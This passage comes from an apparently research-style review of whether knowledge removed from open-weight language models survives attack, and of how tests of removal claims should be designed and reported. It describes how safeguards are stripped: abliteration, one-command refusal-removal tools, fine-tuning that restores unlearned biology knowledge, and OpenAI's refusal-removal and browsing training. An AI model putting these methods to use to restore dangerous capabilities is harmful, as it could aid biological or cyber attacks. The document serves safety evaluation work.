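Guessing is an even bigger problem with four-option questions. A model that picks at random has a 1 − 0.75^*k* chance of being right at least once in *k* attempts, which is 90% for eight attempts. Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each question inflates the score in the same way. Five attacks that only produce random guesses would appear to recover 76% of the answers. Reporting the single attack with the best overall score is more defensible, because an attacker could keep that version of the model and use it for every question.

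An attacker benefits from the best of 128 answers only if they can tell which one is right. They can often check code by running it, but checking 128 conflicting claims about biology could take expertise they don't have.

A model's probabilities can reveal hidden knowledge with fewer guesses. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) restricted a model's output to tokens relevant to the private detail it was supposed to have forgotten, and recovered nearly 97% of postcodes, which would be very hard to guess. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders on models' internal activations and recovered much of the forgotten content even when the models' outputs appeared to leak almost nothing.

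### What WMDP doesn't measure

Even with perfect scoring, WMDP would only measure how well a model answers questions about proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't directly evaluate whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. They point to other ways to study the risk, such as harder question sets that include images and red-teaming exercises.

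The benchmark's questions also share sources with the data that developers and testers use. WMDP's biology forget set includes papers that were used to generate the questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used that set both to build their filter and to attack their models. The WMDP score may therefore fall more after filtering, and rise more after an attack, than the model's overall knowledge of dangerous biology.

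A model can't be judged dangerous or safe from its benchmark score alone. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored above 50% despite being weak for its size, and a filtered model with a low score can still use information in its prompt. Nobody has shown how to convert a fall from 43% to 35% on the robust questions into a reduction in the risk of an attack.

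## Which attackers are realistic once weights are released?

The risk from a model also depends on who would try to restore a removed capability, and with what resources. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it, so attackers differ mainly in their data, compute, skill and goals. The evidence on these differences is uneven because researchers can count the modified models that people publish but can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

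Official testers assume that attackers have full access to a released model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against jailbreak prompts. NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 might resist them better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

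### Ordinary users

Most people who download a model probably don't want to restore anything dangerous. They compress the model to fit their hardware or fine-tune it for their own work. Either can undo unlearning by accident, as the tests of quantization and harmless fine-tuning showed.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, provide more evidence of this from tests of their own unlearning method, K-FADE. The method takes a few large steps instead of many small ones. Each step changes the weights *θ* by

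*η* *G*⁻¹ ∇*L*_F(*θ*).

Here *L*_F rises as the forget set becomes less probable, ∇*L*_F is its gradient, and *η* sets the size of the step. The matrix *G* measures how much a change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse favours changes that have little effect on those predictions.

Eight K-FADE steps, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU lowered the score about as far, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions only a little over half as much as RMU did.

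McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for 200 steps of eight passages each. Training on harmless biology papers restored nearly all of the lost biology score. Training on Wikipedia articles also undid RMU and ELM, another unlearning method, while K-FADE resisted it better. A biology department that fine-tuned any of these models on its own papers could therefore restore the removed knowledge without meaning to.

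McKinney and colleagues say plainly that K-FADE doesn't protect open-weight models. They claim a benefit only where the provider keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune the model through an API. After a customer's training, the provider can add the original unlearning change again:

new weights = *θ*_fine-tuned + (*θ*_unlearned − *θ*_base).

Reapplying the change after the customer's fine-tuning lowered the biology score again, even when the customer had trained on part of the forget set. This takes little compute because the provider has already computed the change. But someone who has downloaded the weights can skip this step. *TamperBench* makes the same distinction between defences. Those that act during or after fine-tuning need a provider who controls the fine-tuning process, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build in all protection before release.

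### Hobbyists who publish modified models

Many hobbyists remove a model's refusals and publish the result. One popular technique, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing and removes it without fine-tuning. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

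In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed that users published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy. Together with merged models, these originals and copies made up less than 0.5% of the roughly 2.67 million public models that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found on the site in February 2026.

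The small share is not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one modified copy of a capable model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten open-weight models and found that, for nine of them, other people had already published versions with refusals removed.

Removing refusals also takes much less skill than it used to. Before November 2025, it required some knowledge of how language models work internally. A tool called Heretic then reduced it to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original models per month before Heretic and about 338 per month afterwards.

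Some of these models reach a large audience. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports about 216,000 downloads for one modified version of Qwen3.5-27B. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. But their count includes models that never had safeguards, such as the most popular one, the original Mistral-7B, with over 19 million downloads. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since the same person or program may download a model many times.

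Taking down the original model does little once other people have copied it. 10a Labs counted 936 compressed copies from one account. That account's models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that further copies are still circulating. Hosting platforms might achieve more by acting against the accounts that make the most copies, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed ones.

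All these counts concern refusals, and they aren't evidence that hobbyists can restore knowledge that a developer has removed. Hobbyists may have had little reason to try, because most developers rely on refusal training. But the counts do show how one person's work can reach everyone else. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 people or groups who had published original models without safeguards. Suppose each had a 0.3% chance of restoring a removed capability and publishing the result. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

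1 − 0.997^1,055 ≈ 96%.

In practice, attackers' attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops a popular tool will stop everyone who relies on that tool. Even so, the risk depends less on the average downloader's skill than on whether the most skilled person willing to publish a modified copy can succeed.

### Criminals

Criminals seem to rely heavily on models that other people have modified. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members showed newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal services.

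10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. One family of modified models, Dolphin, powered 30% of the applications. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. Ollama, a program that makes models easy to download and run, was maturing at the time. A typical builder therefore seems to pick a model that is easy to install and use it without fine-tuning it.

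There is much less evidence about people who want to build weapons. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but this is one unverified claim. Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs set out to find people working on biological weapons. Such people would also have good reason to keep their work off GitHub, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody is trying.

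### Who has the data?

Compute is a weak barrier for a determined attacker, since the fine-tuning runs against filtered models cost tens of dollars and might cost thousands for a much larger model. Skill is a weak barrier too if one capable person publishes the result. Data is the most likely remaining obstacle, but its importance depends on how the developer removed the capability. Training on harmless text can often undo unlearning, so the attacker doesn't need specialised data. If the developer instead filtered the pretraining data well, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

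O'Brien and colleagues trained on WMDP's biology forget set in their long attacks on filtered models. Researchers must apply for access to the set, but this mainly protects the selection of papers, since they come from PubMed and many are available elsewhere.

Only one person would have to repeat that selection, because they could then publish the collection. People already share data for removing refusals, and 10a Labs found 178 datasets that it classified as malicious. If that person also published the fine-tuned model, nobody else would need the data.

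*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the data that could give biological AI models dangerous abilities. It sorts biological data into five biosecurity data levels, from BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions, to BDL-4, which covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms.

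The controls become stricter at each level:

- BDL-1 requires managed access, with records of who used the data.
- BDL-2 also requires users to prove their identity and credentials.
- BDL-3 requires approval for each use. Researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment instead of taking the data away.
- BDL-4 adds screening of users in advance.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release models more safely if attackers couldn't get the data needed for fine-tuning. They base this on the fine-tuning of Evo 2 and on evidence that biological models do worse on tasks involving viruses when trained without virus data.

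But much of the relevant data is already public, and the proposal covers only newly created data. It would not restrict existing virus sequences like those Maiwald and colleagues used to reverse their own filters for less than 80 dollars. It also concerns sequences and laboratory measurements, whereas a language model can learn dangerous biology from published papers.

The proposal could be more effective at limiting new measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. These data are expensive to produce, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to be especially important for dangerous abilities. But they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If such models keep improving, restricting the measurements will help less. The rules would also have to apply in every country with significant biological research.

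An attacker may also need less data than the developer removed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests of ESM3, a protein model whose developers had removed hazardous sequences from its training data. When testers supplied partial information about known hazardous proteins, the model could often reconstruct the rest.

### OpenAI's worst-case attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simulated an attacker much better equipped than the typical hobbyist. They wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become after its release in August 2025. Their attacker has technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and good tools for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers).

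OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could not train an equally good model from scratch. Someone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

Wallace and colleagues first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions. The training data included public and internal question sets, among them WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. It also included laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

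A test that lets the model browse is more realistic in one important respect. Keeping knowledge out of the weights protects less if the model can look it up, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave filtered models the relevant abstracts.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

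Similar training for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

This test measures how capable a model could become, whereas relearning attacks on unlearned models test whether the developer removed a particular body of knowledge. If the model stays below a dangerous level of capability even after a strong attack, a developer may decide to release it whether or not any removal worked.

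OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity content out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and halved the data from several biology-related sources. To check the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

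Wallace and colleagues think this may mean that attackers couldn't improve gpt-oss quickly by training it on more biology data. But halving the data may have removed too little to matter. If 100 documents contain a fact, about 50 remain after random halving, and the model can still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document.

The simulated attacker was also less thorough with data than with compute. Wallace and colleagues didn't continue pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so could have improved the model further. An attacker with those documents might therefore do better than the researchers' worst case. The researchers also note that their training dataset was fairly small and that more elaborate tools might have helped.

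### Added risk over existing models

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. Let *C*(*m*, *b*) be the most dangerous capability that an attacker with budget *b* can get from model *m*. The added capability from a new release is

*C*(new model, *b*) − max *C*(existing model, *b*),

where the maximum is over all the models that the attacker could use instead.

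"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate what attackers could do with it, but didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The paper concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies a similar standard to the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities. In the internal tests, the models performed much like other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

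Thinking Machines Lab doesn't treat that comparison as sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use, for example because the model is easy to customise or can work with images and audio. The company hopes that filtering or later training can reduce dangerous knowledge, but calls this an active research question.

A weakness of the added-risk standard is that every release raises the baseline for the next. If the standard allows each new model to be three points more capable than the best existing one, ten releases can add 30 points without any single release looking dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to also consider the absolute level of risk.

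The baseline has risen since the gpt-oss study. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Another developer could now release an equally capable model and correctly say that it adds little to what is already available.

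How capable a model seems also depends on which models it is compared with. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were public, and reported their findings in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 therefore improved on an existing open-weight model but was well behind the best closed ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and Moonshot later released the weights.

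### What Chinese developers disclose

Developers often give outsiders little information. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, but outsiders can't tell which attackers they considered.

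Some companies are becoming more cautious. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for releasing a model's weights, even if it has already approved the model for its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. The first comparison follows the added-risk standard, while the second uses models whose weights the public can't download.

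MiniMax, a Chinese developer, restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and plans to offer them separately to a limited set of research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests, M4 found serious software flaws and broke some published cryptographic schemes. Anyone with the public weights can fine-tune them, so the restriction is useful against those people only if it survives fine-tuning.

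### Strongest attacker or limited attacker?

The main reason to assume a very strong attacker is that the developer can't withdraw the weights. The released model stays the same while attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a developer who tests only against today's average user may underestimate the risk over the model's lifetime.

An attacker with unlimited data and compute could teach almost any model almost anything. No removal method would pass a test against that attacker, so testers couldn't use the results to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Such an attacker could also train a new model, in which case safeguards in the released one would make little difference.

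An attacker will also choose the easiest route. They have little reason to spend weeks restoring knowledge to one model if an equally capable open-weight model never had it removed. Removal therefore matters most against people who can fine-tune a model but can't train one from scratch, and who don't have an equally good alternative. This supports the limit OpenAI's study places on the attacker. The argument is weaker for the developer of the most capable open-weight model, because attackers have no equally capable alternative to download.

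Delay can be valuable even if a safeguard eventually fails. Thinking Machines Lab favours releasing models in stages, starting with options such as monitored API access and early access for vetted defenders, so that defenders can prepare before everyone gets the weights. This works best for cybersecurity, where organisations can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Safeguards in the weights have delayed attackers much less so far. The long attacks on filtered models took hours to run, so any further delay would have to come mainly from the time needed to find data for the attack.

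The developer of a widely used open-weight model can realistically assume at least one attacker who is skilled, can spend thousands of dollars and can try repeatedly. There is less direct evidence of attackers with millions to spend, but a large developer can afford to simulate one, as OpenAI did. The assumption that attackers have limited data is easier to justify if the developer filtered the pretraining data, though it may hold only until someone publishes a suitable dataset or a model trained on one.

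## How should a test be matched to a claim of removal?

A developer who says that a capability has been "removed" may mean only that ordinary users won't encounter it, or may mean that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch. A test can support one of these claims and provide no evidence about the other.

### Four claims

The table lists four claims, from roughly weakest to strongest. An attack that refutes one claim also refutes those below it, provided the attacker didn't supply the answers. Each row therefore names the weakest attacker that the rows above leave out.

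| Claim | Weakest attacker who could refute it | Control | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users won't meet the knowledge | Someone who asks plain questions in their own words | The original model on the same questions, plus a general-knowledge score to rule out damage | That jailbreaks or fine-tuning would fail |
| Cheap relearning fails | Someone who fine-tunes on about ten harmless texts | A model that never had the knowledge, after the same fine-tuning | That longer training, other texts or other settings would fail |
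| The information isn't in the weights | Someone who trains on some of the removed facts and looks for others | The original model and one that never knew the facts, both after the same training | That no better attack exists, or that related skills are gone |
| Restoring the capability costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it | Someone who has the removed material and trains until the capability returns | An equally able model that never had the capability | That the cost is high |

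With an open-weight model, even a claim about ordinary users needs a fine-tuning test, because many people fine-tune downloaded models for harmless purposes.

The order of the claims also doesn't always hold. If a defence makes fine-tuning unstable, restoring a capability might take as long as teaching it from scratch, even though the information is still in the weights. A tester can check for this by also training the model on an unrelated subject. If the model learns that subject unusually slowly too, the defence has probably made training harder in general. A defence that slows training only on the removed subject would pass this check, so the tester also has to try many training settings. When Deeb and Roger ran their held-out facts test on RepNoise, they searched more widely than usual over learning rates and training lengths, and recovered about as much as they did by fine-tuning the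 original model.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that passing a test supports a claim of removal only for the routes, conditions and times that the tester covered, and that a guarantee would require a mathematical proof. The survey also distinguishes claims about a model from claims about a whole system, which includes any documents the model can access. The developer of an open-weight model can't make a claim about the whole system, because users decide what to put in the prompt.

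### One invented model, four verdicts

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a set of facts and then tests it with four-option questions. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Test | Unlearned model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 64% before unlearning |
| Best of many prompts | 29% | |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 45% | |
| Training on some of the facts, scoring on others | 58% | 65% for the original model, 31% for a model that never knew the facts |

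The scores of 27% and 29% are both close to chance, which suggests that the removal worked. If the model still answers other questions well, the scores support the claim that people who only write prompts won't encounter the knowledge.

Training on the ten examples recovers (45 − 27)/(64 − 27), or 49%, of the lost score. This test has no control of its own, but the model that never knew the facts reached only 31% after much longer training, so better guessing probably explains only a few points of the 18-point rise. The claim about relearning with little training fails if the recovery exceeds what the developer was willing to accept, a limit they should set before the test. If the limit was a tenth of the lost score, the claim has clearly failed.

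The held-out facts test gives the worst result:

(58 − 31) / (65 − 31) = 79%.

This means the attack recovered about four-fifths of what the original model knew beyond guesswork. Sampling error is too small to save the claim that the information is gone. If the tester scored the model on 157 facts, the size of each part in Deeb and Roger's datasets, the 58% has a margin of error of about eight points. Allowing for that error alone, the attack recovered at least 57% of the original model's knowledge beyond guesswork.

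The claim that restoring the knowledge takes as much training as teaching it from scratch needs another measurement. Suppose the unlearned model returns to 60% after training on 3 million tokens of the removed material, and the model that was never trained on the facts needs 30 million to reach the same score. Restoring the knowledge then takes a tenth of the data, so this claim fails too.

The 27% and 29% figures are accurate, but if a developer published only those, anyone who took them as evidence of removal would be badly wrong.

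The rise in score during an attack is also hard to interpret when models start from different scores, as Xiao and colleagues point out. If another unlearning method left the invented model at 40%, and the held-out facts test again raised it to 58%, the rise would be 18 points instead of 31, even though the attacker would end up with the same knowledge. Xiao and colleagues therefore attacked checkpoints saved throughout unlearning and compared those that had nearly the same score before the attack.

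### Comparing with a model that never had the skill

The claim about cost is the hardest to test because the tester needs a suitable model that never learned the capability. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) made such models for chess, where the missing skill was responding to check. They let the models read the replies to check in recorded games but never trained them to predict those replies.

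The researchers compared these models with others that had learned the skill and then lost it, either because training on the replies stopped or through gradient ascent or a method like RMU. They matched the models, which had up to 163 million parameters, on how well each predicted the other moves and how much probability it gave to legal replies.

When trained on the replies, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the models that had it removed needed to regain it. None of the removal methods would therefore support the claim that restoring the skill takes as many tokens as teaching it.

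A shorter test also separated the two groups. Marosi and Antal continued training both without any of the removed material, which was moves made in reply to check. Within 12 steps, models unlearned by gradient ascent scored between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1 on avoiding moves that left the king in check. The scores of models that had never had the skill changed by less than 0.03. This test is benign relearning, and the models that had never had the skill are the right control for it.

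The cost ratio varied by subject. It was 4 to 11 for writing molecular formulas as text, but only 0.8 to 2.7 for a grammar skill in models trained on web text. A tester therefore can't apply one subject's ratio to another.

The control also has to match the unlearned model in general ability, because Marosi and Antal found that a missing skill takes less training to teach as a model improves at everything else. A weaker control would need more training to learn the skill, which would make the unlearning look less effective than it was, and a stronger control would do the opposite.

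They also checked whether capable models learn any new rule quickly. They taught the chess models a scrambled version of the rule for answering check, one that was as hard as the real rule for a model starting from nothing. The models that had never had the skill needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. These models had apparently learned part of the real skill from the rest of the game, so a model that has never been taught a subject may still have learned some of it.

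For the same reason, a model can learn a capability with little training even if the developer kept almost all of the relevant data out of pretraining. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they restored the missing text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It may have needed so few partly because the filter left in 3% of the Rust material.

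A low benchmark score is a poor predictor of how much training an attacker would need to make a model acquire a skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the minimum on a withheld skill and tried to predict which model in each pair would acquire it with less training. Predictions based on the models' scores were right for 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Predictions based on a measure of the models' general progress were right for 85%.

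### Where the published advice differs

Deeb and Roger recommend that developers say whether they are trying to remove information or only to make it harder to access. They also recommend testing on facts that the model learned in pretraining, and releasing the models and code so that others can attack them.

Qi and colleagues put more emphasis on the limits of a claim. They say developers should list the modifications that a defence is meant to withstand, and testers should design attacks against that defence and repeat them with different random seeds. They are also wary of the words "unlearning" and "forgetting", because information often returns after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Together, the two sets of advice cover both what kind of protection the developer claims and how far it extends.

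Yoon, Jun and No (2026) disagree with Deeb and Roger about the goal of unlearning. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* reserves "machine unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of documents. Suppose a developer wants to delete a paper, but a textbook in the remaining data repeats a fact from it. A retrained model would still learn the fact from the textbook, so Yoon and colleagues would expect a correctly unlearned model to retain it. Deeb and Roger would count this as a failed removal because the information is still in the weights.

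The retraining standard suits a deletion request over privacy or copyright, where the source of the knowledge matters. It suits weapons knowledge less well, because an attacker doesn't care which document a dangerous fact came from. Yoon, Jun and No accept that safety work has different goals and want it to use different terms. They describe WMDP as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed, not of unlearning in their sense.

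Their advice on controls is useful for either goal. They ask researchers to name the reference model and say where it came from. If retraining is too expensive, the reference could be a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the unwanted data entered training. Such a checkpoint is unlikely to help with biology papers scattered throughout pretraining, because the model may have seen some of them from the start.

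Researchers also differ on whether to report the worst result or the average. Qi and colleagues stress the worst case, while *TamperBench* reports both and treats the average over malicious attacks as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need to do. That average is useful, but it also depends on which attacks the tester included.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes a modest claim that suits its limited test. It fine-tunes each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set, with one learning rate and at most 500 steps. The paper uses the results only to rank the models and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. Even the ranking might change under another attack, since the comparison of RMU and NPO depended heavily on the fine-tuning data.

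### Who pays for the search?

This advice does not settle who should pay to try enough attack settings. Casper and colleagues consider an exhaustive search too expensive and note that nobody yet knows which settings are essential and which are redundant.

The cost of testing is manageable for small models. *RepSelect* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, used 7,200 runs and 945 processor-hours, or roughly $4,000 to $5,000 at $4 to $5 an hour. Its experiments tuned the unlearning methods and ran one relearning attack after each attempt, so a wide search over attacks would have cost more. *TamperBench* did search over attacks, using computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

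Searching over attack settings costs more when the attack is long and the model is large. If one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, trying 40 settings costs about $2,000. The same search on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $17,000, or about $170,000 if each run also needed ten times as many tokens. A company that can pretrain such a model can afford this, but many university groups can't. An attacker can also stop at the first success, while a tester has to finish the search before reporting a pass.

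The developer is the obvious party to pay for testing, since only it can arrange tests before the weights are public, but it also has the least reason to look hard for failures. Casper and colleagues warn that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that some major developers don't consistently offer legal protection to outsiders who test their models in good faith.

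The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers combine their evidence into a written justification, share it with relevant outsiders for criticism, and perhaps publish a redacted version. This would help others find gaps in the tests, but someone would still have to pay for the missing ones. A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to provide the computing power and an independent group to choose the attacks.

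### What a test report should state

Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the measures that researchers use for tampering attacks, which makes results hard to compare. A report should state the claim and the result that would refute it, followed by:

- **Data.** What the attacker trained on, how much of it there was, and whether it contained any of the answers.
- **Steps and tokens.** Both are necessary, since 500 steps meant about 8 million tokens in one attack in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) and about 2 million in another.
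- **Dollars.** The hardware, hours and assumed price of the strongest run, with the cost of the whole search given separately.
- **Settings tried.** The number of learning rates, random seeds, datasets and types of fine-tuning, and whether the tester adapted any attack to the defence.
- **Worst result.** The highest score from any setting, next to the control's highest score after an equally wide search.
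- **Utility after the attack.** The attacked model's general ability, including on tasks that require written answers.

The worst result is the highest of 40 scores, so it is partly luck. To correct for this, a tester can choose the highest-scoring setting on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an attacked model is still useful. *TamperBench* used 560 questions to enforce a 10% limit on relative loss of ability. For a model that starts at 45%, that limit is 4.5 points, while the margin of error on a single score is about four points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack makes the comparison more precise, but a borderline result still needs a larger test.
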